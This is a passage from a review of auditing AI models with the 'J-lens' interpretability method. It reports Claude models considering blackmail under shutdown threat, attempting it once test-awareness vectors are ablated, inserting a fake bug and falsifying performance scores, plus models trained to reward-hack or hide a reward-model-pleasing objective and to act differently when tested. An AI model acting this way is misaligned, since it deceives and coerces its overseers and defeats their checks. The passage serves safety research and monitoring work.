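Researchers can judge a swap of "France" for "China" because they know which answer it should produce. Safety auditors usually don't know the right answer in advance. They may want to know whether a model has recognised a test, or whether it has a goal it doesn't reveal in its answers, and they can't simply trust the model's own account. Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens in audits of several Claude models and on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

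### The blackmail scenario

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The table shows words from the readouts while the model was reading, before it wrote anything.

| What the model had just read | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | leverage, compromise, scandal |
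| The end of the incriminating email | evidence, confirmed, leaked |
| The announcement of the shutdown | threat, survival, preservation |
| A time close to the shutdown | destruction, death, shutdown |
| The last position before its reply | leverage, threatening, murder, solution |

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, which suggests that the model had noticed something artificial about the scenario.

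Gurnee and colleagues think the model spotted the opportunity for blackmail, saw the shutdown as a threat to its existence and considered coercion. But it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs on six prompts of this kind. An auditor who read the words "leverage" and "threatening" as a plan to blackmail would have been wrong about what the model did. The words may only describe the situation, since any attentive reader of these emails would think of blackmail.

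The researchers then tested whether recognising the artificial setting affected the model's behaviour. They removed the J-lens vectors for "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "benchmark" and similar words at every token position, across the layers with meaningful readouts.

| | Unmodified model | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

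In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The table also shows that in 71% of the unmodified runs, an auditor could have found the model's suspicion in its written reasoning, without using the lens.

As with other steering experiments on sampled text, the ablation may have worked by keeping words out of the model's written reasoning. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model didn't attempt blackmail even in the roughly 52 runs where it never mentioned a test. At the ablated model's rate of 7%, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs is about 2%. This somewhat supports his argument, although those runs may differ from the others in other ways.

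Audits of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release provided more examples. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values. The words fit well, but the transcripts already show the misconduct. In such cases, the lens is probably most useful for directing an auditor to the right lines of a long transcript.

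### Two models trained to misbehave

It is harder to detect a bad disposition while the model is behaving normally. One of the models was first trained on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then taught it to cheat, and it began to misbehave in other ways too. Later safety training improved its behaviour in chats but not on longer coding tasks.

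Gurnee and colleagues used 40 ordinary coding prompts to compare the model after each of these three stages with a clean version. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the top ten in the readout at the start of the reply. One prompt was a request for a function to check credit-card numbers, and the reply had to begin with "I". The clean model's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while those of the other three versions contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately". Over all 40 prompts, almost none of the listed words reached the clean model's top ten.

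These words were already common after training on the documents, before the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat. Reinforcement learning made them more frequent, and safety training made them less frequent. The readout may therefore partly reflect the model's training on a large amount of text about cheating. The words did not appear on prompts unrelated to coding, which is consistent with both the model's habits and the subject of the documents. Nanda is not particularly impressed by this result and suspects that this kind of misalignment has its own strong direction that is easy to detect.

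The other model had learned that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have fixed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It catered to these biases and concealed this. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a model trained without this objective. The logit lens didn't find either word in the misaligned model.

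Nanda finds this much more impressive, because the hidden objective had taken many researchers a while to uncover. But most of the top tokens were ordinary, such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and Gurnee and colleagues already knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to pick those two words out from the rest, which would be easier with a comparison model to show that they were unusual.

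### Why an implanted trait is easier to read

Suppose every document in a training set is about cakes. A model can predict these documents better by adding the same "cake" vector to all its activations, and nothing in the training set penalises this. The vector will then also be present when the model processes text about football.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) looked for such a vector in 33 models with implanted traits. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model and computed, for each of the first five token positions,

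average difference = mean of ( h after training − h before training )

at the middle layer. In a small model trained on false facts about baking, Patchscopes turned this difference into tokens such as "Culinary" and "masterful". The researchers also added the differences to activations to steer the models' writing. An agent that had both kinds of evidence identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

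Removing the shared vector made the models worse at predicting their training documents and better at predicting unrelated text, as expected if the vector came from overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training set mostly eliminated the vector, because such text penalises a constant "cake" vector. In some cases, the mixing also made the model learn the intended trait less well.

A constant vector of this sort could explain why "reward" and "bias" appeared on a multiplication question. Nanda similarly suspects that training on a narrow subject can make a model represent that subject whatever the prompt. If so, the J-lens might be worse at detecting a goal that a model learned gradually from varied data.

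In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method affects how readable a trait is. They trained 61 models of about 1 billion parameters to have one of three harmless traits, such as bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. Readability still varied widely with the training method, whether they used the J-lens, the logit lens, steering or activation oracles. Traits introduced during one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a trait might arise by accident, were often harder to read. Traits learned from the outputs of another trained model were usually much harder to read.

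The other differences between methods did not hold consistently across traits and models. In *AuditBench*, however, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that, among 56 models with hidden behaviours, those trained on synthetic documents were clearly easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. The cheating model's training began with synthetic documents, so it may have been one of the easier targets.

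An auditor searching for an implanted trait can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the prompt, but the cause of an ordinary mistake is often in the prompt itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a function called randomNum(max, min), whose range Gemma-3-27B misstated in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had misled the model, but an auditor who found "max" in a readout would have expected it there because the word was in the prompt.

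The researchers collected many such cases from real conversations and asked an agent to predict which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave the agent no advantage over reading the transcript alone. With Gemma, the tools changed the agent's AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004. Their outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but NLA descriptions explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. The study did not include the J-lens, but there is little reason to expect it to do better, because a list of single tokens cannot express that one thing caused another.

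### An auditing agent with three tools

Thousands of transcripts produce too much lens output to read by hand, so Gurnee and colleagues gave the J-lens to an auditing agent based on Opus 4.6. The agent received a transcript and several claims about what the model had been thinking, and could request a readout at any token. A second version of the agent used an SAE, and a third used an NLA. The test had six transcripts and 18 claims. A language model awarded up to ten points per claim, half for the right answer and half for the quality of the evidence.

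The J-lens agent did slightly better than the SAE agent overall. It matched or slightly outperformed the NLA agent on four transcripts, which covered test awareness, planning a rhyme, misreporting a calculator's result, and repeatedly writing a wrong answer after deriving the right one. On the other two, it did much worse:

| Transcript | J-lens agent | NLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 4.5 | 10.0 |
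| Language switching | 6.0 | 9.9 |

In the reward-hacking transcript, the model answers 42 when asked for an odd number. The J-lens readouts were too vague to establish whether the model knew it had achieved a hidden goal. In the language-switching transcript, a user writes in English about drinking vodka alone at night, and the model replies in Russian. The agent answered no to the claim that the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the prompt, before the word "vodka", because the J-lens showed no specifically Russian tokens that early. It lost points for that answer.

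The J-lens agent lost those points because the reference answers came from the earlier NLA study, which derived them by analysing NLA output. The NLA agent's near-perfect scores therefore partly measure whether a second reading of NLA output agrees with the first. If the early descriptions of a Russian user were confabulated, the J-lens agent's "no" was correct. The faulty training data that the NLA researchers later found explains the Russian reply but does not show what the model represented before "vodka".

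The test may also have put the J-lens at a disadvantage. The agent could see only one layer, to match the NLA study, even though it was instructed to trust ideas that appeared at several layers.

All three versions had a tool, so the scores don't show how well they would have done with the transcript alone. A check by Karvonen and colleagues suggests they might have done quite well. The researchers described four of these behaviours to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, without the transcripts, and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the cause reported in the NLA study was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Both models' training data ended before the NLA study came out, so they could not have remembered the answers.

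### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

Auditors often look for test awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

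A model's behaviour can also keep depending on test awareness after the model stops mentioning the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to Python code more often during tests. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one used them 65 points more often.

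To measure unspoken awareness, Gurnee and colleagues reduced each readout to a single number:

score = mean log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − mean log-probability of 100 unrelated words

The unrelated words were common nouns such as "recipe" and "guitar". The researchers averaged the score over the layers with meaningful readouts and compared it with the output of an NLA-based detector for Opus 4.6. The detector had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions, all at the start of the model's turns. The score had an AUC of 0.853 on those 198 positions and a sample of 594 others.

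Even at that level, most alarms would come from unflagged positions, because flagged ones are so rare. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that 1% of unflagged positions exceed would catch about 20% of the flagged ones. Over the whole set, that is about 40 flagged positions and 940 unflagged ones. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports measurements for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe has an AUC of 0.979, but it detects only 57% of cases when the threshold allows 2% false alarms, and 19% when it allows 1%.

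It is also unclear what the 0.853 measures, because nobody has established that the NLA-based detector is right, and two methods can agree because they make the same mistake. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to play characters such as a demon or a poet. "Fictional" often ranked high at the token that opens the model's turn, but not when the model was responding as Claude. A score based on that word could mistake role-play for test awareness, and an NLA might well do the same. Nanda adds that both methods rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, but still thinks their agreement supports each of them somewhat.

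Gurnee and colleagues also ran checks that don't depend on the detector's verdicts:

- They steered the model towards or away from treating its situation as a test. The score moved in the expected direction on all six sets of prompts.
- They rewrote test prompts to look more like real use. The average score fell on all eleven sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.
- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. Twelve scored above coding sessions, and ten scored above ordinary conversations.

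These results are encouraging, but rewriting a prompt to be less artificial could make "fictional" less likely without changing whether the model represents the prompt as a test. Six evaluations scored no higher than ordinary conversations. Either the model did not represent them as tests or the score failed to detect that it did, and the comparison does not show which.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model that marks its answers with a symbol when it recognises a test, which gives a more independent standard. The two-word score did barely better than guessing when checked against that symbol. The median AUC was 0.66 for the best of ten probes and 0.63 for the best activation oracle score, both below the best lens score. The researchers conclude that none of these methods is reliable yet.

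Even this standard covers only part of the problem. The symbol appeared more often on prompts where the original model remarked on exam-like questions (a correlation of 0.42), but not where it remarked on the intent behind a request (−0.09). In a set of scenarios that tempt an AI agent to act against its employer, the original model voiced suspicions about intent in 13.5% of cases, while the trained model used the symbol in only 0.2%, or 0.4% when told that it was in a test. A poor result against the symbol therefore doesn't show that the lens would fail on the blackmail scenario.

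### A comparison with counting words

A detector that uses activations should at least outperform one that uses only the text. A commenter under *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a test of this, with criteria fixed in advance. The test used a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B and a model known to follow hints in its prompts without saying so. The baseline was TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts, weighted towards words that are rare in other texts. The reported scores appear to be AUCs.

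| Method and data | Score |
|---|---|
| J-lens, new examples | 0.746 |
| Word counts, new examples | 0.690 |
| J-lens, control prompts | 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659) |

The lens was ahead by 0.056, less than the required margin. The commenter concludes that its advantage over reading the transcript is unproven.

The controls were copies of the prompts without the hints, and each copy kept the label of its original. A detector that responds only to hidden hint-following should therefore score about 0.5 on them. The lens scored 0.591, and the whole interval lies above 0.5, so the result is not chance in the usual statistical sense. The commenter calls it "chance", apparently meaning only that the lens showed no strong sign of concealment where there was none.

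The small remaining signal probably comes from the questions. For example, models may follow hints more often on hard questions, and a lens could detect the difficulty even without a hint. If so, more than a third of the lens's lead over guessing (0.091 of 0.246) might be unrelated to hidden behaviour.

This is one forum comment about one trained model, so it is weak evidence. The November 2026 study by Donnelly and colleagues is stronger evidence because it used four sets of prompts and had a label for each prompt. It also shows why a text-only baseline matters, since the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol almost perfectly on one set.

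### Generating a hypothesis and confirming it

Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for suggesting explanations that an auditor has not considered, and less useful for confirming them. Nanda also expects many false positives and would not be surprised if the lens did not help in a particular investigation. However, Nanda thinks almost no existing interpretability method does better.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors lack ideas. They expect that a leading model could nearly always produce a roughly correct explanation of an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. The difficulty is in choosing among the guesses, and the tools they tested gave no advantage there. They see a use for such tools in scanning many transcripts and in working out what trait a model has been trained to have. The J-lens suits scanning because, once fitted, it needs only one extra matrix multiplication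 per layer.

Auditors usually have to confirm a lens reading by another method. If "fake" appears in the lens output while a model reads an email, an auditor can make the email more realistic and see whether the model behaves differently. Renaming the parameters of randomNum was a test of this kind, and it would have been equally convincing whether the idea came from a lens, a language model or a guess.

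Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts but don't call it sufficient for monitoring. A harmful habit that training has made automatic might leave no trace in the readout, and a plan might depend on a concept that has no single-token name. Auditors therefore can't treat a clean readout as proof that there is no hidden behaviour, though they may be tempted to when they distrust the model's answers. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used the J-lens because of such distrust. The model had been rewarded for not citing the tag that marked a statement as true, so its answers were no longer trusted as evidence of what it believed.
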